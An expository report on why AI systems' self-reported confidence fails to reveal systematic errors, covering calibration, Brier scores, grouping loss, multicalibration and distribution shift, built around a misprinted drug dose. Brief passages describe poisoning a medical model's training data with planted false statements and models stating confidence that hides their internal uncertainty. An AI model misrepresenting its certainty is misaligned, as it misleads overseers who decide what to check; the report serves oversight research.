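# Limits of self-reported confidence for revealing systematic error in AI systems

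## Confidence, calibration and systematic error

Self-reported confidence is an AI system's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A language model, a program trained to continue text, can give such an estimate for almost anything it writes. People who oversee these systems cannot check every answer, so they check the ones with low confidence. This saves labour when wrong answers tend to come with low confidence, but it misses confident errors, which are wrong answers given with high confidence. Some of these errors originate in the model's training.

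Suppose a drug's safe daily dose is 5 mg, but every text about it in a model's training data has the same misprint, 50 mg. A nurse asks the model for the dose, and it answers 50 mg with a stated confidence of 97%. The model has learned correctly what the texts contain, and a careful human who had read only those texts would be about as sure. A reviewer who checks only answers with a stated confidence below 80% would miss this error.

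### Four ways to read confidence

In this field, confidence means any number or phrase that someone takes as the model's probability of being right. Verbalized confidence is a figure, such as 97%, or a phrase, such as "almost certain", that the model writes when an overseer asks how confident it is. It is the usual choice for commercial systems because it requires no access to the model's internals.

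Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean over the m tokens of the answer,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long. If "50" has a probability of .98 and "mg" one of .99, the token confidence of "50 mg" is about .985.

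An overseer can also ask the model to judge its own answer in a later query. In the version used in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model receives the question and its own full response and has to choose between "true" and "false". Its confidence, which researchers call P(True), is the probability of the token that stands for "true".

To measure sample agreement, also known as self-consistency, the overseer asks the same question n times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers match the most common one. If f answers match, the score is f/n. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited this measure with 50 samples per question. On four-option questions the score cannot fall much below 1/4 even when the model is guessing, so it is not a probability of being right unless someone shows that it behaves like one.

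For the misprinted dose, all four measures would be high, including sample agreement, because every sample draws on the same misprint. On ordinary questions, the measures often disagree. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probability each model gave to the option it had chosen. Across the questions within a task, the two correlated at only .135 on average, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was higher, at .48, between averages for whole tasks and models, but an overseer has to decide about single answers.

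Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found a similar split on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash, one of their two models, answered 91% of them correctly. The confidence it stated along with its answers was close to that figure, while P(True), obtained through a later query, averaged 78% for the same answers. Rewording that query alone changed the score by .04 to .08 on average and moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of .8. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so the study is a poor guide to which measure is best. The finding that scores change on fixed answers is more solid because it does not depend on counting errors.

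### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of right answers:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p that occurs.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, illustrate calibration with a confidence of .45, at which answers should be right 45 times in 100. Calibration describes a stated set of questions rather than any single answer. A model that answers a thousand questions at 97% confidence and gets thirty wrong is perfectly calibrated on them, and one of those thirty errors can be a misprinted dose.

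Current models are usually overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of eleven models, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that the models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The direction of the error changed with difficulty, so overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in a single average. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they stated 34% confidence against a true chance of about 10%. On easy science and reading questions, nearly all of them were underconfident.

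Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents the cancelling to some extent. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. An audit left 87 problems, and the model settled nine of them.

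| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share settled | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50–.59 | 42 | .525 | .048 | .230 |
| .60–.69 | 19 | .621 | .053 | .124 |
| .70–.79 | 17 | .724 | .176 | .107 |
| .80–.89 | 8 | .825 | .375 | .041 |
| .90–.99 | 1 | .900 | .000 | .010 |

The last column adds up to .513 before rounding. The numbers were close to worthless as probabilities. However, the share of problems settled rises from band to band until the last, which holds a single problem. A mathematician with limited time could have used that pattern. The success rate was 23.5% for the 17 problems with a stated probability of .75 or more, compared with 7.1% for the other 70.

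This second virtue is discrimination, the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is .5 and perfect ranking is 1. The conjecture forecasts reached .714.

A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping an overseer decide which answers to check. Suppose a model is right on half of a set of questions and states 50% confidence for all of them. Accuracy and confidence agree in the only occupied bin, so ECE is zero, but every comparison is a tie, so AUROC is .5. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated such an estimator on 100,000 questions in *Calibration Is Not Enough* and got exactly these values. Another estimator in their simulation is more troubling for oversight. It reported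 how likely a right answer was given the question's difficulty, ignoring the answer itself, and still reached an ECE of .01 and an AUROC of .83. A confidence score can therefore do well on both measures while reflecting only how hard each question is. Such a score could miss systematic errors on questions that are not hard, such as routine questions about dosage.

Real models can also lose discrimination when their confidence scores are so close together that they do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, reports that GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers scores from 90 to 100, with a mean of 98.5, and that 83% of those answers were right.

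Because a constant can achieve a perfect ECE, many researchers prefer the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the true chance of being right is p and the model states c. The expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest at c = p. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule: under it nobody gains by stating anything other than their real probability. The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the statement at all. It shrinks as answers become more predictably right or wrong, so a low Brier score reflects knowledge as well as calibration.

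ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, applied the Brier score to 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but it and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored .103, which makes that contrast thin. The bottom of their ranking is better evidence that accuracy and calibration separate. Someone who picks among four options at random and states 25% each time expects a score of .1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse than that, some of them with reasonable accuracy.

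A proper scoring rule doesn't correct a model's systematic error if the answer key contains the same error. Suppose a model learned from texts that misprint a drug's dose as 50 mg, and it gives that answer with 97% confidence. Under the Brier score, a grader who knows the true dose would give a penalty of 0.97², or about 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. A grader who takes the answer key from the same misprinted texts would give a penalty of only 0.03², or 0.0009, and further training on that score would push the model's confidence from 97% towards 100%.

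### How the measurement changes the result

Token confidence depends on the text before an answer, even when the answer stays the same. To isolate this effect, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, for a total of 20 settings. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then held the guess, the stated probability and the verdict on correctness fixed, and measured the guess's token confidence again after different texts, including the bare question and the full prompt that had produced the guess.

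The average token confidence was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the full prompt, although the model and the answer were the same. Accuracy was higher than the first figure in 18 of the 20 settings and lower than the second in all 20, so the same answers looked underconfident or overconfident depending on the point at which the experimenters measured confidence.

The change of context also affected how the token score compared with verbalized confidence. The gap in ECE between the two scores averaged .304 in the bare context, and the change of context shifted it by .287. For AUROC, the gap was .145 and the shift was .189. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of .702 in both contexts, which was higher than the token score's after the bare question (.568) but lower than the token score's after the full prompt (.757). Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, rescaling the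 token score could not have produced this reversal. In 8 of the 20 settings, under either metric, the change of context reversed which score was better by a margin that statistical noise does not explain.

Most of the effect came from the instruction to give a short guess. When Kim and Kang added only that request, the ranking improved sharply, whereas the request for a probability hardly changed it. The likely reason is that a model can begin its reply to a bare question in many ways, such as with a full sentence, so a terse "50 mg" gets a low probability because of its style. Consistent with this, ECE shifted by .057 or less for four of the five models on multiple-choice questions, where they only had to give a letter. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, showed a shift at least as big on free-text answers. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, showed a smaller shift,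 with no consistent direction under AUROC. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason at length before answering, so the size of the effect in the strongest current systems is unknown.

An overseer can rely on a confidence threshold only for the prompt it was tested with. A token confidence of 0.15 on a dose does not necessarily indicate uncertainty about the dose.

### Random error, ignorance and systematic error

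Whether these measures help also depends on why the answer is wrong. Some errors are random, as when a model drops a digit in a long multiplication but gets the product right on a second run. Sample agreement works well for such errors because they vary from run to run.

Other errors occur when the model has signs that it doesn't know the answer. *ConfidenceBench* includes questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models tended to state about 25% confidence on these, which is the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Many of the answers were wrong, but a reader could tell from the stated confidence that they should look elsewhere.

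A systematic error recurs in the same direction on a kind of question because of how the model was trained. If the training texts all repeat a misprinted dose, the model gives that dose on every run, however the question is phrased, and repeats the error in anything it derives from the dose, such as a weekly total. The standard division into data uncertainty and model uncertainty does not capture this kind of error well. Ulmer and colleagues describe data uncertainty as noise or ambiguity that cannot be resolved, and model uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that more training data can usually correct. The misprint causes neither, because the texts all give the same dose and more text from the same sources would make the model more confident in it.

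*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy", a technical-sounding but meaningless term, to an error in AI training data. According to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*, the term probably arose when software read straight across the two columns of a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 produces the phrase while older models do not, and that it probably entered the training data through Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that many developers use. That would explain why the phrase also turned up in a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

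Alber and colleagues tested a medical counterpart by planting false statements amounting to 0.001% of a training dataset. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The planted statements competed with true ones, whereas no true statement competes with the misprinted dose, which makes it the purer case and presumably the rarer one. Both the microscopy phrase and the planted statements show that training can install specific errors, but neither came with measurements of confidence, so it is unclear how sure the resulting models are.

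### False reports and misplaced certainty

A stated confidence of 97% can mislead by misrepresenting the model's internal confidence. Ulmer and colleagues note that people overstate their confidence to persuade and understate it to be polite. Training can give a model comparable habits. Preference training, which rewards the answers people like best, often makes a model less well calibrated. For example, a model might say it is "97% sure" of a dose while its token probabilities are split, with 45% on 50 mg and 40% on 5 mg. The token probabilities would then show uncertainty that the stated figure hides. An overseer could look for the mismatch between the two measures, or train the model's stated confidence to follow the internal signal.

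Zhang and colleagues distinguish how well stated confidence agrees with an internal signal from calibration, which is how well it agrees with correctness. Success on one does not imply success on the other. They also decline to treat token probabilities as the truth about a model's uncertainty. Kim and Kang's results support that choice, since a token score read in the wrong context would be enough to produce a mismatch with stated confidence.

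In the misprint case, the model's stated confidence of 97% is consistent with its token confidence of .985 and with the agreement among repeated samples. The report accurately describes the model's certainty, but that certainty is misplaced. Training the model to be perfectly candid would not change the 97%, which limits what self-reported confidence can reveal about systematic error.

Showing the model the right answer doesn't reliably help either. Kim and Kang had models rate answers supplied to them. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about the same stated confidence as the correct one, with an average difference of .008. These were errors of every sort, including slips and gaps in knowledge, and the training data presumably held some evidence for the correct answer in most cases, whereas it holds none for the 5 mg dose.

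## Calibration within groups and under distribution shift

Calibration holds only for a given set of questions. If the mix of questions changes, a perfectly calibrated model can become badly overconfident, even if it answers each question exactly as before.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 questions about medicines, and the model states 90% confidence in every answer. On 9,600 of the questions it is right 93% of the time. The remaining 400 concern a family of drugs with misprinted doses in the training texts, and on these it is right only 18% of the time. The number of right answers is

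9,600 × .93 + 400 × .18 = 8,928 + 72 = 9,000,

or exactly 90%. The hospital would conclude that the model is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence about the misprinted drugs is 72 points too high. Those drugs account for 4% of the questions and 328 of the 1,000 errors.

The hospital then opens a clinic that prescribes these drugs often, and their share of the questions rises from 4% to 40%. Accuracy falls to

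.6 × .93 + .4 × .18 = .63,

while the stated confidence stays at 90%. An overseer who checks only answers with less than 80% confidence checks nothing before or after the change, and the share of answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 37%.

Real models state many levels of confidence instead of one, but the same averaging can happen at each level. The questions that a model answers with 90% confidence may include one kind that it almost always gets right and another that it usually gets wrong.

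### Grouping loss

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that estimates cancer risk. Of the people it assigns a risk of 0.6, 60% have cancer, as calibration requires. Yet they could include one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. Grouping loss measures this kind of variation among cases that receive the same confidence score.

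It is one of three parts of the Brier score. Let s be the stated confidence, y the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), c the share of right answers among all answers with confidence s, and q the probability of being right on a question of this particular kind. Then, on average over all questions,

E[(s − y)²] = E[(s − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)].

The term with s and c is the calibration loss, and the term with c and q is the grouping loss. The rest is irreducible loss, which remains even if the model states the right probability for each kind of question. The table applies this decomposition to the hospital's model, with q as the accuracy on each of the two families of drugs. In the last column, the hospital has responded to the shift by replacing every 90% with 63%.

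| | Original questions | After the shift | After the shift, 90% replaced by 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | .90 | .90 | .63 |
| Accuracy | .90 | .63 | .63 |
| Calibration loss | 0 | .0729 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | .0216 | .1350 | .1350 |
| Irreducible loss | .0684 | .0981 | .0981 |
| Brier score | .0900 | .3060 | .2331 |

The replacement removes the calibration loss but leaves the grouping loss unchanged. The confidence is now 30 points too low for ordinary drugs and 45 points too high for the misprinted ones. It is also no more useful for deciding what to check, because an overseer who checks every answer with confidence below 80% used to check nothing and now has to check everything.

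The size of the grouping loss depends on how finely one describes the questions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, then q is either 0 or 1 for each individual question, and no irreducible loss remains. Researchers therefore measure how much of the variation they can trace to groups of some size. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take the answers at one confidence level, divide them into regions and compare the accuracy between regions. If the answers at 70% fall into two equal regions with accuracies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss at that level is at least .1² = .01. It could be larger because accuracy may also vary within a region.

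They find the regions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits on the network's internal representation of each input. They build the tree from one half of the data and measure accuracy on the other half, so that they don't mistake chance differences for real ones. They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found little or no grouping loss on new photographs of the same sort. On 30,000 renditions of the same kinds of objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, most networks had substantial grouping loss. After recalibration, ConvNeXt was well calibrated on the renditions overall but still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed no evidence of grouping loss on the five topics used in training but clear evidence of it on five new ones.

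In the hospital example the grouping loss also grows with the shift, from .0216 to .1350, but it is present before the shift. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found grouping loss in a language model without any shift. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence in each answer by how well the answer agreed with repeated samples. Over all 5,000 people, confidence was close to accuracy. By nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but failed for almost all Indians and Chinese people. It was also worse for obscure people than for famous ones.

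They then tested whether ordinary recalibration helps, using isotonic regression, which learns from labelled answers how to convert old scores into new ones without reversing the order of any two. The clearest case is LLaMA-7B on questions about who composed a piece of music, where recalibration cut the calibration loss from .256 to .002 but raised the grouping loss from .047 to .088. The grouping loss rose in 10 of their 17 combinations of model, confidence score and type of question, probably because isotonic regression often gives neighbouring scores the same new value, which puts more dissimilar answers at one confidence level.

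Chen and colleagues got better results by using a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups and recalibrating each group separately. The grouping loss fell below its starting value in all 17 combinations, and to .009 in the music example. But the method had no advantage on open-ended questions, including a medical set, and it needs labelled answers to find the groups and recalibrate them.

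Calibration can also vary by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across many languages, reports that LLaMA3 is calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, is overconfident in all of them. A test set of mostly English questions would therefore make LLaMA3's confidence look more reliable than it is for users of other languages.

### Multicalibration

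If an average can conceal a bad group, the obvious remedy is to demand calibration inside each group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, called this requirement multicalibration. Someone chooses a family of groups, and the confidence has to satisfy

P(answer is right | confidence = p, question in g) = p

for every group g in the family and every p that occurs, up to a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, so that a question can count at once as a dosage question, a question in Spanish and a question about children.

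Hébert-Johnson and colleagues considered predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A lender could assign everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average probability of repayment. These predictions would be calibrated for the community but would harm its creditworthy members by underrating them. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to language models by contrasting questions about US state capitals with requests for citations in functional analysis. A model can be underconfident on the capitals and overconfident on the citations even when its average confidence matches its overall accuracy.

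Suppose the hospital uses multicalibration, with the misprinted drugs as one of the groups. The procedure finds groups and confidence levels where accuracy differs from the stated confidence, corrects the confidence there, and repeats until no large discrepancy is left. It would lower the confidence for the 400 answers in the misprinted group from 90% to 18% and raise it to 93% for the rest. An overseer who checks answers with confidence below 80% would then check 4% of the answers and catch about a third of the errors.

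The correction also still works after the clinic opens. When 40% of the questions are about the misprinted drugs, the average confidence becomes .6 × .93 + .4 × .18 = .63, which equals the new accuracy. A model that is calibrated within each of a set of non-overlapping groups stays calibrated when the groups change in size, as long as its accuracy at each confidence level within each group stays the same.

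All this depends on the family including the right group. Suppose the hospital divides its questions by language instead, and the misprinted drugs make up 4% of the questions in each language. The model is right on 90% of the questions in every language, so the hospital finds no discrepancy and corrects nothing. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes common practice as testing a fixed list of groups taken from a dataset's metadata, and reports the calibration error of the worst group on the list. For the hospital's model, that error would be 0.72 if the list included the misprinted drugs and 0 if it included only languages.

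The hospital also cannot include every possible group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that calibration on all of them would amount to perfect prediction, which nobody can learn from a limited number of labelled examples. In their simplest analysis, the sufficient number of labelled examples grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and the inverse sixth power of the smallest group's share. Doubling the number of groups therefore raises the bound only slightly, but halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 64. They also give a better bound, but small groups still require many labelled examples. To get 50 labelled answers about drugs that make up 4% of the questions, the hospital would have to check about 1,250 randomly chosen answers.

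Several methods rely less on a list of groups chosen in advance. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) finds clusters in the model's internal representation and adjusts confidence for each, but loses the guarantee that multicalibration gives for a specified family of groups. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that does not require anyone to name the groups to protect, and report that it is part of hundreds of production models at Meta. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) allows groups to be defined by the model's written reasoning as well as by the question and answer. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) searches for regions of over- and underconfidence that an aggregate score misses.

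These methods search more widely, but they can only find groups that can be recognised from their inputs. If the texts on one family of drugs contained a misprint, nothing in a nurse's question would reveal it. An algorithm could still identify the family by the drugs' names if it had enough correct answers about those drugs.

Multicalibration also requires correct answers, even when it is automated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aim to prevent unfairness that arises while an algorithm learns from data, and they explicitly leave aside bias already in the data. If the answer key contains the same errors as the system's answers, neither multicalibration nor the Brier score will reveal them.

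### What recalibration can repair

The clinic changed only the mix of questions. Other shifts change how often each answer is correct, or which answer is correct, and require different data.

| What changes | What stays the same | Data needed for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The questions (covariate shift) | The correct answer to each question | Old labelled answers, new unlabelled questions |
| The frequency of answers (label shift) | How the cases behind each answer look | Old labelled answers, new unlabelled questions |
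| The correct answers (concept shift) | Possibly everything else | New labelled answers |

Under covariate shift, old labels remain valid but represent the wrong mix. The standard repair gives each old example a weight equal to its frequency among the new questions divided by its frequency among the old ones. In the clinic, a question about the misprinted drugs gets a weight of .40/.04 = 10 and any other question a weight of .60/.96 = .625. The weighted accuracy on the old test is

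(8,928 × .625 + 72 × 10) / 10,000 = .63,

so the hospital can predict the drop without checking a single new answer. With the same weights it can also recalibrate the model.

However, the weights have to come from the content of the questions. If the hospital computed them from the model's confidence, which is 90% on both the old and new questions, every weight would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 90%. The new questions must also resemble some of the old ones. If the clinic prescribes a drug that the test never covered, the hospital has no old example to reweight.

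In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) replaced the weights with a simpler comparison. They blurred or otherwise damaged labelled images to several degrees and found the right correction for each degree. For a new, unlabelled set of images, they used the correction from the damaged set on which the classifier's average confidence was most similar. This did well on damaged photographs, sketches and changes between synthetic and real images, and one variant needs no images from the new setting. The method relies on confidence falling when accuracy falls. At the clinic the average confidence is still 90%, so the closest match would be the original, unshifted test.

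Label shift is easiest to see in diagnosis. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have flu, and 90% of those with flu and 30% of the others have a fever. Overall, 60% have a fever, and 75% of these have flu. A model that diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever should therefore state 75% confidence in that diagnosis. In an epidemic the share of patients with flu rises, but patients with flu look the same as before. If the hospital now sees a fever in 84% of patients, it can work out the new share π from

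.9π + .3(1 − π) = .84,

which gives π = .9. The probability of flu given a fever is then .81/.84, or about 96%, and the hospital can correct the confidence without testing anyone for flu.

In real systems, even this repair can fail. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal states of models that answer questions about video, to signal when a model had watched enough to answer. Its expected calibration error was between .10 and .14 on material like its training data and .81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the classifier was right 14% of the time with the old decision threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen on the benchmark itself. Estimating the new frequencies from unlabelled data did not work, because the estimate depends on how many cases pass the old threshold, which was no longer suitable. New labels helped when the frequency of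 the correct signal had changed and made accuracy slightly worse when it had not. Developers need the new frequency to tell which situation they are in, and they may not have it.

A change in the correct answers cannot be detected from the questions alone. If a regulator halves the recommended dose of a drug, nurses still ask the same question, and the model still gives the old dose with the same confidence. Only labels that reflect the new dose can reveal the error. The misprint is a shift of this kind between the training texts and the world, which is why a reasoner who knows only the texts cannot tell that they are wrong, as this report argues later.

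### Experiments on calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known early experiments, reported in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and advertising data, then tested them on increasingly shifted data. They distorted images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each.

One method they compared was temperature scaling, the most common form of recalibration. It divides a model's raw scores by a number T, chosen using held-out labelled data, before turning them into probabilities. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence throughout. Another method averaged the probabilities from an ensemble of ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The table gives the expected calibration error over all distortions.

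| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | .127 | .288 | .102 | .164 |
| Temperature scaling | .049 | .180 | .072 | .129 |
| Ensemble | .037 | .110 | .032 | .053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images and under mild distortion, but did worse than other methods as the distortion grew. Ensembles were the most robust to distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Enlarging a single network did not have the same effect, so the gain does not come from size alone.

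The ranking of methods varied across datasets. On handwritten digits rotated or moved sideways, the best method was one that learns a range of plausible values for each weight, although it was hard to train on larger problems. On the advertising data, temperature scaling had a median error of .113, worse than the single network's .097. The ensemble's median error was also slightly higher, at .100, although it had a better Brier score than the single network under most shifts. When Ovadia and colleagues showed the digit classifiers images that contained no digits, most methods still gave confident answers.

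Experimenters can increase artificial distortions step by step, but these distortions may not resemble the changes in data that occur in a hospital. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore used shifts that occur in practice. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples with different staining protocols, eye scans from different countries and wildlife photographs from different places.

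Two of the earlier conclusions held. Under shift, ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their individual members, whatever other method the researchers combined them with. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network with broad earlier training, were also better calibrated than models trained from scratch. This advantage appeared to come from the earlier training rather than from model size, because larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones.

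For single models, the most effective addition was a set of texture photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues mixed these into the recalibration data, at about a tenth of its size, and labelled them as equally likely to belong to any class. This improved calibration under shift even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. With the textures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifts. But the textures often harmed ensembles, and for single models they sometimes raised the calibration error on unshifted data considerably. A hospital that chooses its method by the results on its own test set could pick the one that does worse at another hospital.

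These gains make sense for unfamiliar inputs. Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree on images like those in their training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their average is less confident where it should be. But ten networks trained on the same misprinted texts would probably all answer 50 mg, and their average would be as confident as any of them. The image experiments do not test this case, because their shifts change an object's appearance but leave its label correct.

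### Language models

Experiments on language models show the same partial success. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, then tested them on questions unlike those used in training. In models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, this training led to lower calibration error on hard science questions (GPQA) and trivia (TriviaQA) than the best method that states confidence once. Some competing methods were slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones but had higher calibration error. The paper treats SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, separately as a more extreme shift, and concludes that calibration on unfamiliar questions remains difficult.

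*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested a preference-trained Mistral-7B on questions from outside its calibration data. At medium and high confidence, the model was right far less often than its probabilities implied. Temperature scaling closed only part of the gap, and the most confident answers were still overconfident. CALM, a method that makes calibration part of training, brought confidence close to accuracy.

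Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a narrower task, can also raise confidence faster than accuracy. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Llama3-8B as it trained on school science questions. Its calibration error reached a minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally. In an image classifier, the added confidence came from examples the network had been unsure about early in training, which it gradually came to classify as confidently as the easy ones. Their remedy penalises the final model for departing from the early model's probabilities. This preserves the early model's uncertainty, so it can do little about errors the model was confident in from the start.

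Calibration has been easier to transfer between languages. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trained a calibration method on mathematics problems in one group of languages, such as the Romance languages, and applied it to the others. Averaged over eight such transfers and several models, the calibration error was .08, compared with .14 for token probabilities, and the Brier score was .14, compared with .17. The method also did best when transferred between sets of mathematics problems or between sets of general questions. However, good calibration on the original questions did not predict which version would transfer. A variant that relied on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when transferred between sets of mathematics problems.

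Even when confidence scores are miscalibrated, an overseer can still check the least confident answers first, as long as lower confidence still means a higher chance of error. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports a case in which this ranking fails too. The paper studied whether a model's confidence can be used to decide when to look up documents for biomedical questions, and compared five scores, including token confidence, sample agreement and verbalized confidence. Under an extreme shift in difficulty, the AUROC was about .5, no better than chance.

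If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores, recalibration that only converts old scores into new ones can't tell them apart. At best, it can assign every answer the average accuracy, as the hospital did with its 63%. The same limit applies to related corrections that depend on the score, including those for conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one.

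### Estimating accuracy without labels

A model in use produces plenty of confidence scores on unlabelled questions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that these questions and scores are not enough for an overseer to tell that accuracy has fallen, let alone which answers are wrong.

Suppose an overseer knows the joint distribution of questions x and correct answers y in the old setting, p_old(x, y), and the distribution of questions in the new one, p_new(x). With no restrictions on the model, the overseer can determine the model's accuracy in the new setting if and only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possibility for p_new(y | x), the distribution of correct answers to each new question. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible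 predictor.

If what the overseer knows determines the correct answers, the overseer can mark the model's answers against them. But if two accounts of the correct answers fit everything the overseer knows and differ on some questions, the overseer can't calculate the model's accuracy from the data. A model that follows one account on those questions is more accurate if that account is true than if the other is, and the data fit both.

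Garg and colleagues give an example with two overlapping bell curves, and the flu example shows the same thing with simpler numbers. The model diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever, and it is originally right 80% of the time. The hospital then sees the share of patients with a fever rise from 60% to 84%, but has no test results.

Suppose an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 90%, and patients with flu are as likely to have a fever as before. The model is right about the 90% of flu patients who have a fever and the 70% of other patients who don't, so its accuracy is .9 × .9 + .1 × .7 = .88.

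If instead the hospital admits more patients with fevers, and a fever is as good a sign of flu as before, the model is right for 75% of the patients with a fever and 87.5% of those without. Its accuracy is .84 × .75 + .16 × .875 = .77.

If a new virus causes the fevers and nobody has flu, the model is right only about the patients without a fever, and its accuracy is .16. The unlabelled data are identical in all three cases, so a method that estimates accuracy correctly in one case must be wrong in the other two. The hospital has to know something about the cause of the fevers to tell which case it faces.

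The proof does not rule out methods that work under common kinds of shift, and Garg and colleagues propose one called average thresholded confidence. If a model is right on 80% of the old labelled questions, they find the threshold that 80% of its old confidence scores exceed. They then estimate its accuracy on new questions as the share of new scores above that threshold.

For a temperature-scaled network on naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 points for averaging the model's confidence. The errors were larger when the new images showed subtypes missing from the training data, as when a network is trained on some dog breeds and tested on others. On one such benchmark, under the same kinds of distortion, the average error was 4.2 points for familiar subtypes and 11.4 points for new ones. On another, it was 10.3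 and 18.3 points. The method still beat its competitors in these tests, and averaging the confidence was off by 29.9 points on the second benchmark.

New subtypes are close to the case that matters for systematic error, because they add questions that a model may get wrong for reasons its old test never exposed. The method would fail completely at the hospital's clinic, because every answer has a confidence of 90% both before and after the shift. Any estimate computed from the scores alone would therefore stay the same, although accuracy has dropped by 27 points.

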